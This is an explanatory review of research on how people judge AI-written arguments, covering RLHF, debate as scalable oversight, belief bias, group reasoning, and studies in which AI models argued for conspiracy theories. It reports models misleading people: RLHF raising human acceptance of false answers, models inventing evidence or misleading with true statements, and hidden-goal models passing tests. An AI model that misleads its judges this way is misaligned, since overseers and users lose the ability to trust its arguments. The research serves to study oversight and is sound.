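# Persuasiveness versus correctness in human judgment of arguments from AI systems

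## What separates a persuasive argument from a correct one?

An argument is persuasive if it moves its audience towards its conclusion. It is correct, or sound, if its premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. People argue because they expect persuasiveness and correctness to go together, and they often do, but an argument can have either without the other. The difference matters more in practice now that AI systems write arguments, because people use those arguments to decide what to believe, and developers use people's judgments of them to train further systems.

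Suppose an AI system submits a ten-page argument that a certain training method cannot produce a model that hides its goals. The system defines a hidden goal, works through how the method rewards a model at each stage, and concludes that a hidden goal would never earn the model any reward and so would not develop. A researcher looks for a gap in the argument, finds none, and is convinced.

No current test would tell the researcher whether the claim is true, because a model that hides its goals well behaves under testing much like a model with nothing to hide. The word "cannot" also extends the claim to models that nobody has trained yet, so clean results on any number of models would not establish it, though one model caught hiding a goal would refute it. Researchers also cannot safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. *Automated Alignment Is Harder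 Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this last point about alignment in general, meaning whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers intend. Researchers have to study stand-ins instead, such as honesty evaluations, probes of a model's internal workings, and experiments on models deliberately trained to have a flaw. Someone must then judge, again by argument, how far the results bear on the real question.

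If the system had submitted a program for sorting a list, the researcher could have run it. Tests can miss bugs, but a failed test shows that the program is wrong, whatever anyone thought of the code. If the system had submitted a mathematical proof in a formal language, software could have checked every step, regardless of how elegantly the proof was written. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks crisp because success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. They contrast these with fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Formal checking is useful because informal proofs can be compelling but false, and they list such proofs among the errors of recent language models.

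The researcher's problem is a fuzzy one. It concerns a conceptual alignment claim, which is a claim about making AI systems safe. Such a claim rests on reasoning and definitions, and no available experiment or proof can settle it.

### Judges and known answers

A judge is a person who reads or hears arguments and decides whether a claim is true, or which side is right. A language model that does this is an LLM judge. Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves a judge towards its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. To measure it, an experimenter needs the judge's opinion before and after the argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), for example, judges chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read a debate and did both again.

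Measuring correctness also requires a ground truth, an answer known to the experimenters against which they can score the judge. Researchers put much of their ingenuity into finding questions that have a ground truth judges cannot simply look up. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and questions about long passages for which several readers without a time limit had determined the right answer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective stories with known culprits.

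Ground truth of this sort can itself be unreliable. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked their debaters afterwards whether the official answer to each reading question was right. The debaters called it totally ambiguous 10% of the time and thought it was wrong another 3% of the time. The researchers estimated from this that the best accuracy any judge could expect was about 92.5%.

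When the correct answers are known, an experimenter can compare how well true and false claims persuade. The false acceptance rate, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, is the share of false claims or unsound arguments that a judge accepts. The truth advantage is the amount by which true claims persuade more than false ones when advocates argue both with equal skill. Skill must be equal because a clumsy case for the truth can lose to a polished case for a falsehood just because it is argued less well. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by applying the same rhetorical devices, such as needless jargon, sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. If a device helps whichever side uses it, it is making arguments more persuasive without making them more correct.

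Researchers have to test case by case whether a truth advantage exists and how large it is. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held, but that their arguments against their own beliefs tended to be rated higher for quality in side-by-side comparisons. This is indirect evidence at best, because a model's beliefs are only a rough proxy for the truth. It does show that an argument can rate well on quality without being the more persuasive one.

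### Human judgment as a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards answers that sound right, whether or not they are correct.

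Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot fully check themselves. Most use AI systems to help with the checking, for instance by breaking a hard task into parts that a person can assess.

Debate is one such method. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which two AI systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on a truth advantage, which it states as the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

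The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions before deciding whether to accept that answer. The experimenters assign the adviser the correct answer half of the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person faces one unreliable expert and nobody argues for the other side.

### How much a conviction is worth

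The researcher in the opening case wants to know how far being convinced should raise the probability of the claim. Probability theory gives the answer in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(convinced | true) / P(convinced | false)

The prior odds are the odds the judge would have given before reading the argument, and the posterior odds are those justified afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a judge is convinced when the claim is true than when it is false. A ratio of 1 means the judge's conviction is not evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means it is evidence against the claim.

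Suppose a judge accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones. For simplicity, this example assumes that all arguments for true claims are sound and all arguments for false claims are unsound, although in reality a bad argument can be made for a true claim. The likelihood ratio for an accepted argument is then 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. If the claim had a 50% probability beforehand, the judge's acceptance raises the odds that it is true from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%.

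If someone then tunes the unsound arguments until the same judge accepts 70% of them, the ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, and the judge's conviction implies only a 53% chance that an argument is sound. The judge may be as careful and as confident as before, since only the arguments have changed. Selecting arguments for human approval can have this effect even if nobody intends it. A 70% acceptance rate for unsound arguments is plausible, since Wen and colleagues found that people's false acceptance rate on one set of questions rose from 46.7% to 70.2% after RLHF.

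The final probability also depends on the starting one. A researcher who gave the claim a 20% chance before reading would move to 33% with the first ratio and to 22% with the second. Remaining unconvinced is also evidence, and the tuning weakens it too. With the original arguments, the judge rejects 60% of unsound arguments and only 20% of sound ones, so rejecting a case should lower the judge's probability from 50% to 25%. After the tuning, the same rejection lowers it only to 40%.

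Both rates depend on the conditions of the task as well as on the judge. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to answer a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a longer limit might well have produced different rates. Nobody can measure the rates for the claim about hidden goals, because there is no stock of similar claims with known answers on which to score the researcher. Any likelihood ratio for that claim has to come from tasks with known answers, on the assumption that people judge the two kinds of argument about equally well.

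### Two ways to be wrong

A judge can err by accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Experiments often report only overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, which combines the two errors. When half the claims are true, a judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones is right 70% of the time, and so is a stricter judge who accepts 50% of true claims and 10% of false ones. But the stricter judge is five times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one, so a claim with a 50% chance of being true has an 83% chance once that judge accepts it. The first judge's acceptance raises the chance to only 67%.

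Michael and colleagues found a similar contrast in their consultancy experiments. Their judges answered questions about science fiction stories that only the adviser could read, an arrangement known as information asymmetry. Judges were right 74% of the time with human advisers, many of them competitive debaters, and 80% of the time with GPT-4, a difference that was not statistically significant. But judges tended to err by trusting human advisers too much and GPT-4 too little. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4, but judges also disbelieved GPT-4 in 26% of the cases where it argued for the right answer.

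| Judge and source of arguments | Accepts true | Accepts false | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 40% | 70% | 2.0 | 67% |
| Worked example after tuning | 80% | 70% | 55% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Stricter judge | 50% | 10% | 70% | 5.0 | 83% |
| Human advisers (Michael and colleagues) | about 88% | 40% | 74% | about 2.2 | about 69% |
| GPT-4 as adviser (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 13% | 80% | 5.7 | 85% |

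The 88% is inferred from the overall figure, assuming that human advisers argued for each answer equally often, and the last two columns for both experiments are also calculated from the published rates. Judges' accuracy differed by six points between the two kinds of adviser, yet being persuaded by GPT-4 was more than twice as strong a sign that the answer was right as being persuaded by a human. Michael and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 being bad at defending wrong answers, so its botched lies gave it away. A system that lied more fluently would not give judges that clue.

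Accuracy is also misleading when true and false claims are unequal in number. If 90% of the answers in a set are correct, a judge who accepts everything scores 90%, with a false acceptance rate of 100% and a likelihood ratio of 1. For this reason, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used macro-F1 instead of accuracy to evaluate LLM judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two scores.

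Averaging over judges can hide as much as averaging over claims. Carro and colleagues instructed LLM judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about a topic, then exposed them to a consultant. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges who began with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those who began with the false one. Because these changes nearly cancelled, overall accuracy only fell from 51.5% to 48%, even though the consultant had talked judges out of both right and wrong answers.

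The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. Elasky and colleagues point out that in training, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a deserved reward. The difference is probably larger in the opening case. A researcher who wrongly rejects the argument gives up a useful training method, perhaps only until somebody makes a better case for it. One who wrongly accepts it may help deploy a model with hidden goals that nobody is looking for any more.

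## What makes people accept an argument?

How often a judge accepts true and false claims depends on what the judge bases the decision on. Psychologists have studied this for decades, and their results seem to conflict. In experiments on persuasion, people often accept a claim because an expert made it, because it was easy to read, or because they had come across it before. In experiments on group problem-solving, people with the wrong answer often give it up when somebody explains the right one, while people with the right answer rarely switch to a wrong one. Much of the difference comes from the kind of question people were asked.

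### Two routes to persuasion

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, distinguishes two ways a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people think through the reasons the message gives. On the peripheral route, they follow a cue that takes little thought, such as the speaker's expertise or charm. People do more "elaboration", the model's term for thinking about the content, when they have both the motivation and the ability.

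*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports what became the standard test. In it, 145 students at the University of Missouri listened to a recording that proposed a compulsory exam before graduation. Half the students learned that the exam might start the next year, and half that it would start in ten years, when it could not affect them. Half believed a high-school class had prepared the proposal, and half believed it came from a commission under a Princeton professor. The recording had a strong version, which cited evidence such as rising test scores at universities with the exam, and a weak version, which relied on opinion and anecdotes, such as one about the author's friend who had taken a similar exam and now held a prestigious job. Both versions contained eight arguments, so students could not judge their strength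 by the number of arguments.

The table gives the students' average attitudes to the exam, roughly in standard deviations. Students who heard no message scored −0.18.

| Exam would start | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

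Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments averaged about 1.1 points higher than weak ones, and the source made a difference of 0.1 points. Among the other students, argument strength made a difference of about 0.3 points and the source 0.7.

Other experiments found the same pattern with different materials. Chaiken (1980) varied the number of arguments and the speaker's likability, and Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, used magazine advertisements with sports celebrities. However, the dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* says that tests of whether personal stakes make people process messages without bias have produced "somewhat unstable results". Many Labs 3, a large replication project, also failed to reproduce the related finding that argument quality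 matters more to people who enjoy thinking. A later replication at nine sites, with an improved procedure, did find this effect, but it was much smaller than in the original study.

Knowledge also affects how people respond to a message. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, found that people who could recall relevant information apparently used it to criticise a message they disagreed with, and changed their opinions little. People who could recall less seemed to rely on external cues and were easier to persuade.

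None of this shows that careful readers favour true claims. Petty and colleagues picked strong arguments from a pool that had mostly prompted favourable thoughts in a pretest, and weak ones from a pool that had mostly prompted counterarguments. A "strong" argument is therefore one that convinces people who think about it. *The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion* objects that researchers in this tradition have treated argument quality as a convenient tool without explaining why some arguments persuade more than others. An experiment in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* suggests that the usual materials also confuse an argument's strength, roughly how believable it is, with its valence, roughly how attractive the consequences it describes are. A researcher who reads closely should be less swayed by an author's reputation. But a false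 argument that stands up to close reading would count as strong in these experiments, and close reading would make it more persuasive.

### Ease, repetition and confidence

People can mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they read and understand a statement, for a sign of truth. Repetition is one source of fluency. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave students lists of sixty plausible statements, some true and some false, on three occasions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time. The average truth rating of these twenty rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the other statements stayed about level.

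This illusory truth effect has replicated well. *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis of 51 studies, estimated its size at between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations. *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the relevant facts.

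Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, got a similar result without repetition. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as they would by guessing, and the easy-to-read ones more often. Most participants probably had no other basis for judging, so we can't infer from the result how much fluency matters to someone working through a ten-page argument.

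Relying on fluency can be reasonable. If the people around you mostly repeat true things, a familiar statement is more likely to be true than an unfamiliar one. But fluency is little evidence of truth when a writer can make a falsehood as clear and familiar as a truth.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) had participants read about a psychological finding along with either a good explanation or a circular one that only restated the finding. Some versions also contained irrelevant neuroscience. Lay readers and students on a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying when they included it, especially the circular ones, but neuroscience experts did not. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with other students and found that irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of good and circular explanations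 alike, while adding brain images did not raise them further. The needless jargon that Liu and colleagues put into AI debates may appeal to judges for a similar reason.

A speaker's confidence is another cue, and psychologists call reliance on it the confidence heuristic. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, by Trouche, Sander and Mercier, reviews the evidence, including an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. On these small numbers, pairs were only about 1.7 times as likely to follow the more confident member when that member was right as when that member was wrong.

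### Believable conclusions

People also judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Psychologists study this belief bias with syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, asked people to judge only whether syllogisms were valid. People accepted 89% of valid syllogisms and 71% of invalid ones when the conclusion was believable, compared with 56% and 10% when it was unbelievable.

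These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 for believable conclusions and 5.6 for unbelievable ones. So when a person accepts an argument for something they already believed, their acceptance is hardly any evidence that the argument is valid. It is much better evidence when they did not expect the conclusion. Readers are entitled to count prior knowledge in favour of a believable conclusion, but it is a mistake to count that knowledge again as the apparent strength of the argument.

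Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, give an example of an invalid syllogism with a believable conclusion: no writers are actresses, and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, which would still hold if every writer were a famous woman and some other famous women were actresses. On the account that Massolo and colleagues favour, people who like a conclusion look for one situation in which the premises and conclusion are all true, and stop once they find it, which is easy. People who dislike a conclusion look for a situation that refutes it, and that search would expose an invalid argument.

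Massolo and colleagues also tested whether discussion helps. In their first study, 119 Argentinian students judged eight syllogisms alone, and another 120 judged them in groups of three to five that had to agree on each answer. The acceptance rates and likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from their published scores.

| Who judged | Conclusion | Accepted if valid | Accepted if invalid | Likelihood ratio |
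|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Believable | 84% | 39% | about 2 |
| Individuals | Unbelievable | 53% | 12% | about 4 |
| Groups | Believable | 95% | 51% | about 2 |
| Groups | Unbelievable | 69% | 9% | about 7 |

Groups did better than individuals overall, but they accepted more of the invalid arguments for believable conclusions. Massolo and colleagues suggest that several people looking for a situation that supports the conclusion are more likely to find one. Their statistical tests seem to treat the members of a group as independent even though they gave a joint answer, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. A second study, with 115 students, found a gap in the same direction on these syllogisms, but the gap was too small to rule out chance. At the least, discussion did not remove the bias when everyone in the group was likely to share it.

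### Why the right answer wins in a group

Discussion makes an enormous difference on some other problems. The best-known is the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants must decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

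Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The correct choice is E and 7, because either card could turn out to have a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other, which would break the rule. The 4 cannot break the rule, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. The K cannot break it either, because the rule only concerns vowels.

A person who has seen this can explain it in a few sentences: "Imagine there's an A behind the 7." The listener can picture turning the card and see that the rule fails. Someone defending the 4 can't give a similar example, because neither a vowel nor a consonant on its back would break the rule. Both people agree that the test is whether a card could break the rule, and of these two cards, only the 7 could.

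Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, found that 9% of students working alone solved the selection task, compared with 70% of groups that discussed it. Their experiment included only 20 groups, but others have repeated the result. Massolo and colleagues cite increases from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63% in later experiments. Some improvement is expected simply because a group has more people. If each of five members has a 9% chance of finding the answer alone, at least one will have it in about 38% of groups. The 70% success rate implies that some groups found the answer during the discussion, although no member had it at the start. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, found that most people, including specialists, underestimate how much discussion helps on this task.

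Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain such results with their argumentative theory of reasoning. They propose that people reason mainly to convince others and to assess what others tell them. If so, people should be lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments, since others will soon object to poor ones, and more exacting when they evaluate someone else's. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), they say people are "much more objective and demanding" when evaluating others' reasons than when producing their own. Mercier concludes in a review that reasoning works better the more opinions conflict, because people then devote more of their effort to evaluation.

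A group might also reach the right answer because its members defer to whoever sounds surest. Trouche and colleagues designed a series of experiments to separate the two explanations. Most of the experiments used this puzzle: Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that it cannot be determined, because they aren't told whether Linda is married. The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her, and he is married.

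Participants first solved a problem alone and then read one written argument for a different answer, which they believed came from another participant. Nothing in the text showed how confident its author was. Across three versions of the experiment, people who began with the usual wrong answer switched to the right one in 124 of 289 cases (43%). People who began with the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one switched in none of 74 cases. People who were very confident in a wrong answer were no less likely to change their minds than people who were unsure.

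In a control experiment, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, so that "cannot be determined" became correct. They then showed people the original arguments for both answers. Only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly switched, so the wording that had persuaded many readers before had almost no effect once the logic no longer supported it.

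They also had students solve the original puzzle in groups of three to five. Success rose from 22% for individuals to 63% after discussion. In all 11 groups where somebody had found the answer alone, the group adopted it, even though in four of them the most confident member had started with a wrong answer. Three other groups found the answer when nobody had it at the start. But accepting the answer did not always mean understanding it. Of the 55 students whose groups got it right, only 31 could then solve two new problems of the same kind.

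Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, also found that a counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. People don't have to be on the same side to learn from each other. Maciejovsky and Budescu, in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, found that people learned as much when competitive auctions replaced discussion of the selection task.

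This comparison does not show how often the wrong argument would convince someone with no opinion, because the people who resisted it had already solved the puzzle. Participants' first answers suggest that it would convince most people, since the great majority had produced much the same argument themselves. In the first version of the experiment with this puzzle, 35% of those with the usual wrong answer chose the highest point on the confidence scale, so confidence was a poor guide to correctness before people heard the opposing argument.

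### Demonstrability

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin offered a way to reconcile these findings with the ones on persuasion, using the concept of demonstrability, which is how far someone with the right answer can show others, by standards they share, that it is right. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, set out four conditions for it. The group must agree on a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, and must have enough information to solve the problem. The members who are wrong must know the system well enough to recognise the right answer when they see it, and the member who is right must have the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it. When all four conditions hold, one correct member is usually enough to convince a group, a pattern Laughlin called "truth wins".

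Several failures of discussion fit this account. In one, a group rejected the right answer to the puzzle about Linda even though a member had found it, and Trouche and colleagues excluded the group from their analysis for that reason. The group had followed the logic but argued that "married" and "not married" do not cover everyone, since widowed people and those in civil unions might fit neither. Once its members no longer shared the puzzle's definitions, the demonstration did not convince them.

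In a study by Levin and Druyan, 13-year-olds gave worse answers to a physics problem after discussing it. The problem depended on the difference between standard and angular speed, which the children had presumably never learned. Trouche and colleagues suggest that, given what the children knew, the wrong answer may have had the better arguments behind it, much as able people once had good reasons for mistaken theories of physics. This should worry anyone who judges arguments in an immature field, because the children may have weighed the reasons properly and still been led away from the truth.

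Time also affects how well people recognise a correct answer. In the experiments in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups tried to work out a rule from examples. They matched their best individuals at rejecting implausible rules, but only their second-best at recognising correct ones. With more time, they matched the best at both.

The scale below runs from the most demonstrable kind of question to the least.

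| Question | Shared standard | What usually decides a discussion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Doing the sum again | The right answer, with exceptions | Tested |
| Logic puzzles | Going through the possible cases | The right answer, except where an invalid argument has a believable conclusion | Tested |
| Factual disputes with no source to hand | Records or measurements that nobody present can consult | Confidence and numbers | Tested on general-knowledge questions, inferred for public controversies |
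| Philosophical questions | Partial agreement on logic, little on premises or definitions | Unclear, and perhaps not the truth | Inferred |

A group may not accept the right answer even when arithmetic can prove it. In a well-known problem, a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. Adding up the payments shows that he makes $20, but many people think he makes $10. When Trouche and colleagues gave groups of ten-year-olds a similar problem about a stamp collector, only 8 of the 13 groups in which a child had the right answer adopted it, and the most confident child often prevailed. Earlier researchers had found the same with pairs of adults.

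Trouche and colleagues cite work by Asher Koriat showing that, for general-knowledge questions, one can reproduce a group's decision by adding up its members' answers, weighted by confidence. Someone who remembers a date correctly cannot prove it from memory, so the others have little besides that person's confidence to judge by. If the group can look the date up, the correct answer becomes easy to demonstrate. A question's place on the scale therefore depends on how the group can check the answer as well as on the subject.

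The classification of philosophical questions rests mostly on reasoning about Laughlin's conditions rather than on direct tests. Stanovich and West (1999) came close to a test when they gave people arguments for both sides of several problems, including Newcomb's problem. In this thought experiment, a highly reliable predictor has already put money in boxes according to its forecast of what you will choose. On most of the problems, more people moved towards the answer the researchers counted as correct than away from it. But philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, so researchers cannot count a move towards either answer as a move towards the truth. Experts have also long disputed base-rate problems, which ask how far background frequencies should affect a probability. On these, the arguments for the official answer were no more convincing than those against it. Training in philosophy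 does not provide a standard for correctness either, since professional philosophers' verdicts on moral cases vary with the order in which they read the cases.

Conceptual alignment claims are probably near this end of the scale, although researchers have not tested them in this way. A single argument can also contain very different kinds of steps. In the argument about hidden goals, a reader could go through the cases, as with the four cards, to check whether a particular training rule ever rewards such a goal. There is no comparable set of cases for checking the next step, that training only produces goals it rewards.

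## Can AI systems persuade people of false claims as easily as true ones?

AI systems can produce evidence, real or invented, faster than a reader can look it up. To test whether true claims are still more persuasive under these conditions, experimenters have the same model argue for true claims with some people and for false claims with others, which keeps the skill of the arguer roughly equal. When the model may say anything and people cannot check it, true claims have little or no advantage on average. So far, restricting what the model may say has favoured true claims more reliably than people's own scrutiny has.

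### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The experiments included only people who answered between 25 and 75. An AI model then argued for or against the theory in a text chat that typically lasted five to ten minutes, and the participant rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a false claim.

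Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The model received the same instructions whether it was arguing for or against the theory, apart from which side to take, and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the sizes of these effects was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval ran from about 1 point in favour of the truth to 4 points in favour of falsehood, so any average advantage for the truth was probably small. The study had no control group, because earlier experiments of this kind had found that people who chatted with an AI about something else hardly changed their beliefs.

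The later studies used GPT-4o as OpenAI released it, GPT-4o instructed to be accurate, and several newer models. The last column of the table shows what share of the model's checkable claims supporting the theory were rated false by an automated fact-check.

| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed (Study 1) | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
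| GPT-4o, standard (Study 2) | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate (Study 3) | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Study 4) | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Study 4) | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 (Study 4) | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The fourth model in Study 4, GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Its developer had evidently trained it in a way that favored true claims over false ones. The participants were about as easy to persuade in either direction as those who talked to the other models.

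Participants in Study 1 also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the model that argued against the theory) and said it gave them more new information. Costello and colleagues suggest that surprising claims seem more informative. They also point out that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the model that argued against the theory had to challenge their existing views. Participants in Study 2 showed the same preference. One sentence about the pooled data from all four studies reports higher ratings for the model that argued against the theory, but this conflicts with the paper's abstract and may be a slip.

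Although the averages were similar, the two sides differed in how many people changed their minds completely. In Study 1, arguing against a theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved only 7% that far. If only a change that large counts as being convinced, the likelihood ratio is about 2.3. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in Study 4. However, the true side in these experiments nearly always rejected a theory, and people may find it easier to drop a suspicion altogether than to become certain of it. Testing true claims that sound unlikely would help separate this explanation from the possibility that true claims are more convincing.

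False beliefs were also easy to correct. After the chat, the researchers told everyone in the misled group that the AI might have lied to them, and a second AI went through the false claims one by one. In Study 1, belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 4, people who had been argued out of a theory by a model went through the same procedure and kept their new view. This is encouraging, but the correcting AI had the full transcript and the first model's instructions, which showed that the first model was meant to mislead. Someone reviewing an argument of unknown quality doesn't have that information.

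In Study 4, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the chat, and said how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Private beliefs changed by about the same amount in both cases. The researchers suggest that people take more care over what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, people's willingness to share a claim publicly may be a better guide to its truth than whether they privately find it convincing.

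### Misleading people with true statements

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. They did not preregister this study separately, so they call its results exploratory. Arguing against a theory worked about as well as before, but arguing for a theory raised belief by only 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 in Study 2.

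Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not follow its instructions. In about 15% of the chats in which it was told to promote the theory, it made no real attempt to do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by nearly 8 points in the rest to produce the overall average of 4.55. A model that follows instructions to argue for a false conclusion can therefore be quite persuasive. Among conversations where the model would have argued either side, promoting a theory was about 3 points less effective than attacking it, a barely statistically significant difference.

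The 5.9% of claims for the theory that were still false might explain these 8 points. But belief also rose in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by an average of 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. The researchers did not assign accuracy at random within each study, so other features of those conversations may have contributed. Even so, the models evidently could mislead people without making many false statements.

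Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. For example, an argument that governments spray chemicals from aircraft ("chemtrails") could mention that some governments have secretly released substances over their own cities, that cloud seeding exists, and that aircraft trails vanish within seconds on some days and linger for hours on others. These statements are all true, so someone who checked each one would find no errors. The argument misleads by leaving out that how long a trail lingers depends on the humidity and temperature of the air.

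Costello and colleagues describe this as a gap between local truth (the accuracy of each claim) and global truth (the accuracy of the conclusion). The accuracy instruction mainly improves local truth, but it also makes false conclusions harder to defend, presumably because fewer true statements appear to support them.

### What makes an AI system persuasive

The largest study of AI persuasion concerns political opinions rather than false beliefs. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100 before and after a chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The chats shifted final ratings by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive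 chat. The researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings of a sample.

They tried several ways of making the models more persuasive:

| Method | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
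| Sending the reply that a reward model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o (March 2025 compared with August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
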